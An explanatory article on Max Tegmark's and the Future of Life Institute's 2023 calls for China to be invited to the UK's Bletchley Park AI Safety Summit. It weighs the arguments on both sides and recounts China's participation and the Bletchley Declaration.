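# Max Tegmark's call to invite China to the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

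## What did Tegmark say about inviting China, and when?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, wanted China to attend the AI Safety Summit, the first international summit on the dangers of advanced AI. In August 2023, he told a newspaper that the summit could be a "turning point" if China attended and might do harm if it did not. For most of that summer, the British government would not say whether it would invite China. It confirmed on 19 September that it had, and a Chinese vice-minister spoke on the opening day of the summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

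### Tegmark, the pause letter and the plan for a summit

Tegmark is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum that October, also lists posts at two MIT research centres, one for AI and physics and one for brains and minds. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 and is its president. FLI is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies.

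FLI is best known for the pause letter, an open letter to AI laboratories dated 22 March 2023. According to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written by Aguirre as FLI's executive director, it called for a pause of at least six months on "giant AI experiments", meaning work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No pause followed. Six months later, Tegmark said in an interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), that he had never expected an immediate one. He had wanted people to be able to voice their anxiety about AI without being dismissed as Luddites.

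Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was in Washington when he announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day before he met President Joe Biden, according to the Manila Bulletin's *UK to host world's first AI summit* (2023). The guest list was vague from the start. In the press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government promised a meeting of "key countries", leading technology companies and researchers, who would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. Downing Street mentioned only like-minded countries, which The Independent took in June as a hint that China would be left out.

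Others had called for China to be invited before Tegmark did. The Independent reported in June that senior Conservative MPs were urging Sunak to invite China. On 18 July, The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023) carried another appeal, which argued that it made little sense to exclude people who led parts of the field and were raising legitimate questions about how to respond to it. On 21 August, the Labour MP Darren Jones argued in an opinion piece for UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, that China "ought to be" at the summit, though he conceded that tension between Beijing and Washington would keep military uses of AI off the agenda. Tegmark's call was published two days later.

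### The interview of 23 August

Tegmark made the call explicitly in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. O'Callaghan spoke to him for *Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance* before the government had announced a guest list or a date. Tegmark thought the summit could be a "turning point" for AI safety standards if a Chinese delegation attended, but that it "may make things worse" otherwise, because China might conclude that Britain and the West were trying to turn AI into a weapon against it. He praised Sunak as perhaps one of the few world leaders who understood the danger, then said, "But if he does not invite China I will withdraw this statement." He was sure China would be happy to accept.

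He also told O'Callaghan that world leaders at the summit should issue a joint communiqué committing themselves to improve AI safety, and should recognise that all nations would gain from working together on it. Both aims are modest and concern what governments would say to one another, which helps explain why he cared so much about who attended.

O'Callaghan quotes the warning about making things worse in full and attributes it to Tegmark by name. "Turning point" is a two-word quotation inside O'Callaghan's paraphrase. The pledge to withdraw praise for Sunak is also quoted in full, but it comes in a passage that opens with Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak, and O'Callaghan identifies the speaker there only as "he". Grammatically, "he" refers to Clifford, but it is fairly safe to infer that the speaker is Tegmark, since an adviser to the prime minister would hardly threaten in a newspaper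 to take back a compliment to him. The speaker also predicts in the same passage that America, Britain and China will all become dramatically richer if they get AI right, and Tegmark made almost the same prediction to Albergotti a month later.

The newspaper's headline said that the summit's success "rests" on China's attendance, which O'Callaghan's opening sentence softens to "rests largely". The newspaper put neither phrase in quotation marks. Tegmark's quoted words are more cautious, with a "may" and a "could" in the key sentence, but also harsher, because he thought that a summit without China might not just fail but leave relations worse than before.

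Tegmark did not call such a summit meaningless in this interview, or in the FLI documents and Semafor conversation that followed in September.

### FLI's recommendations of 10 September

Eighteen days later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) put the request in writing. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with a letter from Aguirre and Tegmark to Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary. They thanked Sunak for convening the summit and reminded him that the pause letter had called for governments to step in if the laboratories did not pause quickly. They wanted governments at the summit to reach a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks were, to make explicit that the problem was global and that parts of it needed a unified response, and to accept the need for urgent intervention, with binding law where appropriate.

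FLI mentioned China in its advice to the British hosts, below the letter, but not in the letter itself. It asked them to involve "all major AI powers" and listed Brazil, China, the European Union, India, Japan and the United States, in alphabetical order and without singling any out. FLI also advised Britain to have its embassies in key capitals hold briefings on AI safety, and to avoid relying too heavily on the transatlantic relationship. It recommended keeping autonomous weapons off the agenda, because governments were already moving towards a treaty elsewhere and too many subjects could slow progress on civilian AI. Jones had also expected military AI to be left out, but because of the rivalry between China and America.

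The document is milder than the August interview in that it contains no ultimatum and no forecast of what would happen if China stayed away. It is also more specific, with separate advice for the Chinese government. FLI advised Beijing to tell other governments about its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, the rules it had just enacted for systems that produce text and images, and to open a dialogue with the United States despite their economic and strategic competition. FLI gave Washington the same advice about dialogue, in the same words with the countries swapped. In both cases it compared AI to climate change, as a threat that demands cooperation even between states that can cooperate on little else. It also advised the United States to speed up binding legislation and not leave the global conversation about rules to Brazil, China and Europe.

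A seat for China would have meant little without something to agree on, and FLI supplied a draft declaration. Under it the participating governments would:

- meet again in six months, and every six months after that;
- spend more public money on AI safety research;
- adopt national safety strategies, with independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release, monitoring of large concentrations of computing power, tighter security at the leading companies, and limits on open-source models above certain thresholds of capability;
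- set up a working group to design a new global agency, which would advise on safety standards and see that countries kept to them;
- encourage leading companies to share information with the British government's own AI task force.

FLI hoped the agency's blueprint would be ready by a second summit, which it suggested holding in May 2024. FLI's proposal went well beyond the communiqué Tegmark had described to O'Callaghan. It asked governments, including those of China and the United States, to accept outside audits of their companies' most dangerous systems and the prospect of an international body checking compliance.

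FLI wanted China's government to attend the summit, and its document advised taking a "truly global perspective", but none of the sixteen people it proposed was listed with a Chinese post or affiliation. Four were suggested as speakers for the summit's sessions, and twelve as experts for the preparatory meetings and later working groups. Most worked at universities, companies and research groups in Britain and North America.

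*Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, an issue of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) monthly newsletter, put the point about China more bluntly. It warned the organisers against turning the summit into a contest of "the West versus China", letting technology companies write the legislation, and attending only to existential threats or only to present-day harms. The same issue reported that Britain had confirmed China's invitation, "as encouraged by FLI". FLI had indeed encouraged it, but this is not evidence that its encouragement was decisive, since MPs had been pressing for the invitation since June.

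### The anniversary of the pause letter

Tegmark called for China to be invited in August and early September, before Britain confirmed the invitation on 19 September. He later gave a round of interviews to mark six months since the letter, which fell on Friday 22 September, but by then the open question was how large a part China would play.

In the anniversary week, Tegmark came closest to calling for China's invitation in a press statement of 21 September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). He said that "every concerned party should have a seat at the table", that there should be no "second-tier" participants, and that effective coordination would require "meaningful participation from all of us". He did not name China. His remark about second-tier participants could refer to China being admitted on lesser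 terms, but it could also refer to smaller countries or campaigners like FLI, so quoting it as a demand about China adds something he did not say. He also did not say whether the summit would be meaningful without the participation he wanted.

FLI's newsletter also lists Tegmark's interviews with Semafor, the Guardian, Wired and MIT Technology Review, and a panel organised by Reuters. The Guardian published its interview on 21 September. In The Decoder's report *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, Tegmark calls the competition between companies to build more powerful systems "a race to the bottom" and considers the letter a success even though no pause came.

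Tegmark discussed China in an interview with Albergotti of Semafor, an American news site, published on 22 September. Asked how a pause in the West could bind China, Russia and others, he replied that "this US-China problem is overhyped" and that technology lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He said each government should first gain the ability to stop its own companies from doing something reckless, and that the governments should then talk, much as the Soviet Union and the United States once did about nuclear war. Later in the interview he mentioned the November summit as a place where politicians could act on ideas that were already available, but he did not connect it to China or say who should attend.

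The Reuters panel took place the same day. Reuters Events' registration page, *The AI Pause* (2023), lists Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Gaia Dempsey, the chief executive of the forecasting site Metaculus, with Axel Threlfall of Reuters as moderator. The advertised subject was whether humanity had already lost control of AI. In Stern's (2023) write-up for the Institute for Supply Management, *When Push Comes to Shove in the Race for AI Systems*, Tegmark mentions China once, as a country that had decided to stay away from human cloning. Russell told the panel he hoped the summit would bring an international regulatory process, joint research on safety and a consensus on specific rules. Stern does not mention the invitation, but this is weak evidence that Tegmark said nothing about it, because the write-up is careless with details. It misspells Russell's name as "Rossell" and assigns the British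 summit to the European Union.

Aguirre made the strongest statement about China that week. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, of 22 September, he called it "absolutely critical" that China play a leading role in the summit. This went further than Tegmark's request in August, when the question was whether China would attend at all. Aguirre acknowledged that Beijing's regulation of AI had implications for surveillance, but he thought its approval process for chatbots and similar products proved that a government could slow the release of AI if it wanted to. Readers could easily attribute Aguirre's words to Tegmark, since the two run the same organisation and had signed the same letter to Sunak twelve days earlier.

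The claim that the summit would be "pointless" without China came later, from Petropoulos rather than Tegmark. *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless* appeared as an opinion piece in the London newspaper City AM in the week before the summit. By then Sunak had invited China and was facing an outcry over it. Petropoulos defended the invitation, but argued that there was barely any point in having the conversation unless China agreed to rules on AI.

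## Why invite China, and why not?

Tegmark gave his reasons for wanting China at the summit in two conversations a month apart, with O'Callaghan in August and Albergotti in September. Neither contains the whole argument in order, but put together it runs like this:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, and loses control of it, people everywhere die.
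2. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, so it has its own reason to stop Chinese companies from building such a thing. It has already restrained its technology companies more than Washington has restrained American ones.
3. If AI stays under control, China and the West both become much richer.
4. A summit without China could persuade Beijing that the West meant to use AI against it.

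The shared danger, the Party's self-interest and the shared gains are reasons to think China might agree to something. Only the worry about how Beijing would interpret being left out is a direct reason to invite it.

### How strong is Tegmark's argument?

"It doesn't matter whether you're American or Chinese once you're extinct," Tegmark told Albergotti. That is hard to dispute, since a system that had escaped human control could harm people in any country. But in 2023 it was conjecture whether anyone would build such a system and whether it would escape. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) placed the loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and said that some experts thought it would never happen. Tegmark's argument also depends on Chinese leaders believing in the danger, because a government will not make concessions to avoid a catastrophe it considers imaginary.

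Some Chinese scientists believed that AI could pose an existential risk. In October 2023 researchers from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened it with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The joint statement, published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the Berkeley research group CHAI, warned that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". It recommended compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, independent audits, and immediate shutdown of any system that crossed specified red lines. Four of the nineteen signatories held posts at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing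 Academy of AI.

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared the same month. Its 25 authors included two other scholars at Chinese universities, Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao. The paper warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the version that *Science* published the following May named human extinction as a possible result.

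Tegmark signed the Ditchley statement, so it is not independent support for his view, and both documents came after his August interview. There was some earlier evidence. Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, written before the government had published detailed aims for the summit, mentions that a number of prominent Chinese academics had signed a public statement on AI risk that year. Their signatures show that the concern had respectable supporters in China, but leave open whether anyone in power shared it.

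Tegmark's claim about the Party combines a fact with a guess. China had indeed regulated its AI companies, while the United States had no comparable law. China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, eight days before Tegmark's interview appeared. They require companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and, if a service could sway public opinion, to undergo a security assessment. But the Measures mostly govern what a chatbot may tell the public, and they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A company could lose control of a superintelligence well before offering it to anyone. Bengio and colleagues saw a similar gap in several governments' early AI rules, including China's, which tended to leave out military systems and systems still in development.

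Tegmark was guessing at the Party's motive when he said it was "terrified of some Chinese company building a super intelligence and overthrowing them". He offered no evidence, and a fear of dissident speech explains the Measures at least as well. A party that wants control may also want powerful AI under its own command. Tegmark partly anticipated this objection. He pointed out that private industry did most of the research in both China and the West, so a government able to restrain its companies could prevent most of the danger. That was a fair description of 2023, but the situation could change.

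Each side may want to develop advanced AI first, which weakens the prospect of shared riches as an incentive to cooperate. Tegmark described this problem among companies, comparing them to drivers racing towards a cliff in thick fog, many convinced that the technology would give them enough power to stop everyone behind them. Governments can reason in the same way. Shortly before the summit, the Biden administration tightened export controls on advanced AI chips, which Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) expected to hold back China's ambitions.

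Chinese state media offer some support for the worry about a snub. China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) appeared on 18 September, the day before Britain confirmed the invitation. But a state newspaper has an obvious interest in making this complaint, and politicising AI is a lesser charge than turning it into a weapon. The invitation did not end such complaints. In Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023), Chinese observers saw the invitation as recognition of China's importance but still doubted that the summit would achieve much.

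US chip controls gave Chinese leaders more reason to suspect the West of using AI against them than exclusion from the summit would have. According to Chatham House, the day after the United States updated its export controls, Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures".

### Other reasons to invite China

British ministers argued for inviting China mainly because of its weight in AI, so their case did not depend on any theory of the Party's motives. On 26 June, two months before Tegmark's interview, Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry), the minister for AI, told the House of Lords that China ranked second in the world in AI and that the government "would not therefore envisage excluding China" from discussions of frontier risks (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He added that Britain would need to be fully aware of the risks of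 involving it.

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, gave much the same reason when he confirmed the invitation. HuffPost UK quotes him as saying that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in ...". That day an MP asked what assessment the government had made of the effect on national security. The junior technology minister Paul Scully replied four weeks later, repeating Cleverly's sentence almost word for word. His reply, *China* (Scully, 2023), called the invitation a matter of national interest and did not mention any assessment.

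Sunak argued in his speech of 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. This argument required him only to invite China, whether or not he believed that it would come or would keep to what it signed. He also did not need to share Tegmark's view of superintelligence, since the dangers he dwelt on included terrorism, cyber-attacks and biological weapons. He wanted the summit to produce a first international statement on the nature of the risks and a panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the science.

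In UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones*, Jones proposed a more permanent arrangement, a club of the most advanced AI nations, similar to the G7, that would include China and bring in technology companies. He called an agreement to create it the "minimum level of success" for the summit. He did not expect a regulator with enforcement powers, because he thought the Americans would never let one give orders to American companies, "especially when they fear that China will just do what it wants anyway".

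The most detailed case for inviting China came from a workshop that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held for a small group of experts without government involvement. Garfinkel and Heim report that several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks. The G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) and American-led meetings would exclude China by default, while the United Nations, which includes it, might struggle to make progress. They also thought that inviting China to a later summit might achieve much less. Chinese AI policy still had a certain "plasticity", which could fade quickly as Beijing wrote its own rules and took public positions, and China would more readily adopt a framework it had helped to create. Nor did they think export controls would solve the problem, because the controls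 would probably only delay China's ability to build dangerous models.

This improves on Tegmark's argument by explaining why the invitation had to come in 2023, but it rests on a judgement about Chinese politics that nobody could check at the time. If the workshop's reasoning was right, the opportunity was already narrowing in August, when the Interim Measures took effect. Fynn Heide, the only participant Garfinkel and Heim name, studied Chinese AI policy and argued that the summit could influence China for the better. He later signed the Ditchley statement alongside Tegmark, so some of the people making these arguments were closely connected.

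### Objections and replies

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, asked him in a letter the week before the summit to withdraw the invitation. In the letter, which City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes at length, she accused the Chinese state of using technology to oppress millions of people and to attack freedom and democracy. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and so had a fundamentally different attitude from the West.

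Truss and Tegmark both assume that the Party wants above all to stay in control. Tegmark inferred that it would restrain its companies, while Truss inferred that it would use AI against its own people. Both could be right, because a government can use AI to watch its citizens and still fear an AI that it cannot control.

Camrose replied to Truss in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the world could not have a Chinese method of ensuring safety and a separate one for everybody else, because that "would not be safe". On this view, a difference in attitudes is a reason to invite China. He had already warned in UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023) that leaving China out risked a "bipolar world" in the handling of frontier AI.

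That does not answer Truss's moral complaint, since a seat at Bletchley Park would lend some respectability to a government she accused of oppression. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", according to HuffPost UK. Cleverly replied that Britain could protect its institutions, stay aligned with its partners and still engage with China where that served the national interest. This policy is reasonable, but it leaves open which kinds of engagement serve that interest.

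Truss also cited Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In 2020 Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, decided to remove its equipment from Britain's 5G networks. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes in full the passage in which Truss called this "the correct call then". She thought the decision should have guided the invitations to Bletchley Park. Camrose answered that the summit was about safety. He told City A.M. that Britain was "absolutely not talking about innovations within AI" and would not want to share those with anyone but its allies.

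Camrose's distinction undermines most of the Huawei comparison. Equipment inside a phone network may give its maker lasting access, whereas a delegate at a two-day meeting hears only what others choose to say. The distinction would be harder to maintain in joint research. Bengio and colleagues list methods for making an AI system reliable, or for finding out what it can do, as safety work, but these methods would also help a company build a better product. Chatham House thought Britain was likely to invite China into a new international research body, where officials would have had to decide which findings were safe to share.

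One participant at the GovAI workshop opposed the invitation for a more practical reason, that China's presence could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim write that other governments and organisations might be less keen to take part, that there might be more discord, and that people might avoid some subjects with Chinese representatives in the room. Chatham House described an underlying expectation that Britain would align more closely with the American approach to China, which made the invitation look contradictory.

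Garfinkel and Heim replied that smaller side meetings would partly solve the problem. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that the British government did something similar when it reserved the second day for like-minded countries. But each meeting that China cannot attend gives Beijing some reason for the suspicion that Tegmark hoped to avoid.

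### The spying case

The invitation became even more awkward when news broke, in the week before Cleverly's announcement, that police had arrested a Conservative parliamentary researcher earlier in the year on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied it. HuffPost UK reported that some Conservative backbenchers wanted Sunak to formally classify China as a "threat", but he would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge".

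In April 2024 prosecutors charged the researcher, Christopher Cash, and an academic who had taught in China, Christopher Berry (not the minister Jonathan Berry), with breaking the Official Secrets Act by passing on information useful to an enemy. Both men denied the charges and the Chinese embassy called the allegations fabricated, according to Associated Press' *UK drops charges against 2 men accused of spying for China* (2025). Prosecutors dropped the case on 15 September 2025, the month before the trial was due to start.

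The prosecution failed because of a gap in the evidence about China itself. Parkinson (2025), the director of public prosecutions, told parliamentary committees that under the 1911 Act his lawyers had to prove that China was an "enemy". In this case that meant an active threat to national security between the end of 2021 and February 2023. The government's witness, a deputy national security adviser, would not say so, and pointed out that successive governments had declined to describe China in those terms. The same reluctance had annoyed Sunak's backbenchers in 2023.

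The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy investigated the collapse. It found that the process was "shambolic" at times but that there was no coordinated high-level effort to bring the case down, according to Wired-GOV's *China spy case* (2025). In its *Espionage cases and the Official Secrets Acts*, published with the government's reply in February 2026, the committee traced the root of the problem to the outdated Act. It was also surprised that prosecutors had thought their evidence too weak to put before a jury.

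No court convicted either man, so the affair is not a proven case of Chinese espionage in Parliament. But the wider worry about Chinese espionage did not depend on this case. The same government witness stated that China's intelligence services "conduct large scale espionage operations against the UK". That is a good reason to guard British secrets from Chinese visitors, but a weaker reason to refuse to discuss AI accidents with them.

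### Would China keep its promises, and could talks work without it?

Truss wrote that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to what such a summit agreed, and she blamed its "cavalier attitude to international law". Sunak answered that a serious strategy had to include an attempt to engage China. Truss's doubt that China would keep its promises was separate from Sunak's doubt that promises from everyone else would be enough, and a person could consistently hold both. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who favoured a tougher line on Beijing, held both. He told Forrest and Devlin that China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but he still called the invitation "broadly good news" because he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had started.

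How much China's reliability matters depends on what it promises. A statement that AI carries certain risks, which was Sunak's main aim, commits a government to very little. The outside audits and international agency in the Future of Life Institute's draft would have needed a way to detect cheating. Tegmark's comparison with the Cold War is relevant because America and the Soviet Union reached agreements without trusting each other, partly by using satellites to monitor each other. He told Albergotti that the huge computing facilities used for advanced AI were also detectable from space. But he expected future systems to need far less hardware, and if he was right, satellite monitoring would become less and less effective.

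Whether talks could succeed without China depends on their purpose. Bradford (2023) wrote that British officials could either invite China or hold a more exclusive meeting of the G7 and other countries committed to liberal democracy. The exclusive meeting could have achieved a good deal, because leading companies had already given Britain privileged access to their models, as Sunak noted, and testing those models did not require China's consent. But Western governments could not have learned there whether China would slow down if they did. As Jones had noticed in August, if Americans refuse a strong regulator because they expect China to ignore the rules, distrust of China limits what Western governments can agree on even when China is absent.

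## How was China invited, and what did it do at the summit?

### The invitation

When Tegmark's interview appeared on 23 August, the summit had no public guest list. Sunak had appointed the technology investor Matt Clifford and the former diplomat Jonathan Black on 10 August as his representatives to organise it. Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a law firm's briefing published that day, listed China's participation among the open questions and reported doubts that the summit would happen on time.

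Cleverly visited China at the end of August, the first foreign secretary to do so in five years. On 16 September, Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported in the Guardian article *Sunak may ban China from half of AI summit amid spying concerns* that Downing Street had already invited China, but that Sunak was considering keeping its officials out of half the meeting. Cleverly's announcement on 19 September therefore confirmed an existing invitation, and his statement did not give the date Britain sent it.

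*China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reports that Downing Street would not say that day whether it had invited Xi Jinping himself, and that it left Beijing to choose its representative. Reporters asked whether China now counted as one of the "like-minded" countries for which Sunak had originally intended the summit. His spokesman replied that China was "an authoritarian country and represents a significant challenge", and that Britain should engage with it only when this served the British public. Clifford and Black were still working out China's role with Beijing. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reports that the Chinese embassy in London could not immediately say whether China would attend.

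On the morning of 26 October, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told BBC radio that China had accepted. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) quotes him as adding that ministers would "wait to see everyone who actually turns up". Sunak gave his speech on AI later that day, and Forrest and Devlin report that he could not say "with 100 per cent certainty" that China would be there. China had already replied to the invitation, although Sunak's remark suggests otherwise when quoted alone. Neither man would promise that Chinese officials would attend. They did, and Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November.

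### Did Tegmark influence the decision?

Clifford gave the most useful account from inside the government in a March 2024 podcast interview with Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. He said the government's position "early on" was that an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible unless Britain at least invited China, and that senior politicians had talked about this in public. He gave no date for the decision and did not mention Tegmark or FLI when he explained it.

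Camrose's statement to the House of Lords in June fits Clifford's description. If the government had decided in principle to invite China by then, Tegmark's call came too late to affect that decision. But Clifford didn't join until August, so he may have learned of the earliest discussions from colleagues.

Although a minister did not "envisage" excluding China, the government had not yet invited it and avoided the question throughout August. Tegmark's interview and FLI's recommendations appeared in the weeks before the Guardian reported the invitation, so they could have helped officials who wanted to go ahead. But Cleverly, Sunak and Clifford all explained the decision by citing China's importance in AI, and none credited a campaigner. This evidence does not settle whether the campaigning influenced the decision, nor does FLI's remark that it had encouraged the invitation. The most likely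 reading is that Tegmark added a well-known voice to a case that ministers had already largely accepted.

The US government's opinion probably mattered more. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes the invitation as a "very big call" by the prime minister and says he presumably got American consent.

Tegmark was right in August that China would be glad to accept. When Clifford went to Beijing for talks before the summit, he was "pushing on an open door", more so than he and his colleagues had expected. The Chinese government was keen for its academics and some companies to attend. At the Beijing Academy of AI, researchers gave a presentation on the same dangers that worried Western specialists, including AI that copies itself without human help and AI that helps make biological or nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that Chinese researchers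 took the danger seriously, though a presentation to British visitors is a poor guide to what the country's leaders believed.

### Who came, and what Wu said

The official list of confirmed attendees, UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has five Chinese entries: the government, Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety. The list also includes FLI. Baidu is absent, although its Ernie Bot was the Chinese product closest to ChatGPT. *5 Takeaways From UK AI Safety Summit* (Wodecki, 2023) reports that the Chinese government's delegation came from the science ministry.

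Wu shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened its controls on chip exports to China two weeks earlier. A Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE (2023) quotes the official translation of his speech. Wu said that China was willing to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides" and to contribute to an international mechanism for governing AI, and that all countries, whatever their size, had "equal rights to develop and use AI". Horsfall writes in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Wu wanted countries to share their knowledge and make AI available to the public "on open source terms". Developers publish open-source models for anyone to download, run and alter.

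Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interpreted both points as complaints about America. He told Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that the line about equal rights alluded to the chip controls, and that China benefited from the open release of models at a time when some people in the West were turning against it. His interpretation is plausible, since Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had made a similar complaint two weeks earlier. Clifford later said that the most compelling argument against open models in America was that China would be much further behind without them.

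But China was not alone in supporting open models. Wodecki notes that Dowden told Politico there should be "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way". At least one discussion with a Chinese participant was also more cautious about openness. Yi Zeng, one of the Ditchley signatories, chaired one of the eight roundtables on the first day, on unexpected leaps in AI capabilities. UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the British summary of these sessions, records concern at Zeng's table that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities once it is released. The group agreed that open models help research and transparency, but thought the promise of benefits did not justify rushing safety tests. The summary covers the whole group's discussion, so it does not show what Zeng himself thought.

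### What China signed

The participating governments published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. News reports disagreed about whether 28 or 29 countries had signed. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 29 original participants, made up of the European Union and 28 countries, including China and Britain. Henshall, who wrote of 29 countries, evidently counted the EU as one. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, so there are now 29 countries and the EU.

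The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because the models did not do what people intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The text does not mention human extinction, which was Tegmark's main concern.

Governments agreed to identify and study shared risks together, and to develop their own policies in response, which could include safety tests and greater openness from AI companies. They also promised to support an international network of AI safety research and to meet again in 2024. Their rules could differ, because the Declaration recognises that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

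Clifford explained the Declaration's status to MPs a week later, in evidence published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). "It is not a treaty," he said, but a public statement that created no formal obligations. China had promised to keep talking, to study the risks with others and to make its own policy. These promises were so loose that a government would find it hard to break them, which limits the value of China's signature.

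The Declaration came close to the joint communiqué Tegmark had wanted in August, but fell far short of FLI's September draft. FLI did get the short interval between meetings that it had asked for, since South Korea agreed to host the next summit about six months later. Clifford told the committee that this was "a bit of a coup".

British officials had not expected much more from a text that China would sign. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the summit had a global layer, which the government always expected to be "thin", and a much thicker layer of cooperation within the West. He doubted that even the thin layer would have been possible in May 2024. His explanation was that in November 2023 the Chinese felt "very behind" in AI and American chip controls seemed to be working, but Huawei's progress with its own chips soon restored their confidence. He was unsure of this, and wondered whether he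 was being too pessimistic. Participants in the GovAI workshop had also feared that the opportunity would pass quickly, as Beijing's policies hardened.

### The second day

Forrest and Devlin's report that Britain had reserved the second day for like-minded countries was only partly true. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there were two sets of meetings on 2 November. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, and China "participated fully". Sunak chaired the other, on security cooperation, for like-minded governments and AI companies only. Donelan met Wu separately that day.

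The main result of the ministers' meeting was an agreement to produce a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI before the next summit. Yoshua Bengio would lead the work, and each country would nominate experts to advise him, mostly academics from outside government. The report would summarise existing research without recommending policies. According to the UK Government's summary of the second day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), ministers at Donelan's session also discussed disinformation and deepfakes in the many elections due the following year.

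China did not join the agreement reached at Sunak's meeting on testing AI models before their release. UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States, the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list includes neither China nor any Chinese company. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated advanced models built in their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security and the public. They planned to share the results where they could do so safely. UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) likewise attributes support for the science report to all the countries present, but the testing agreement only to "a number of countries".

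When the Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked about a reported disagreement over testing, Clifford said there had been none. The British had decided early on not to include China in that conversation, so China had not refused to sign. One reason, Clifford said, was that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, which put them "in two separate universes". The other was that the governments in Sunak's meeting shared values and had worked together on security for years, which mattered because the tests would be intrusive.

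The second reason explains the guest list better. Western AI companies had many customers in India and Brazil, yet neither country was in the room. The "separate universes" also existed only for AI that companies provide as a service. Anyone in Britain could download an open model from China, and Wu had just asked for more open models. Bell pointed out that the commercial separation might not last. Clifford replied that China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, though he hoped standards would converge.

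Chinese commentators had already criticized the arrangement. Qin An, a Chinese security specialist, told the Global Times that a partial ban would reflect a Western habit of provoking confrontation. He accused the "like-minded" countries of following America in forming a "small circle" that excluded China.

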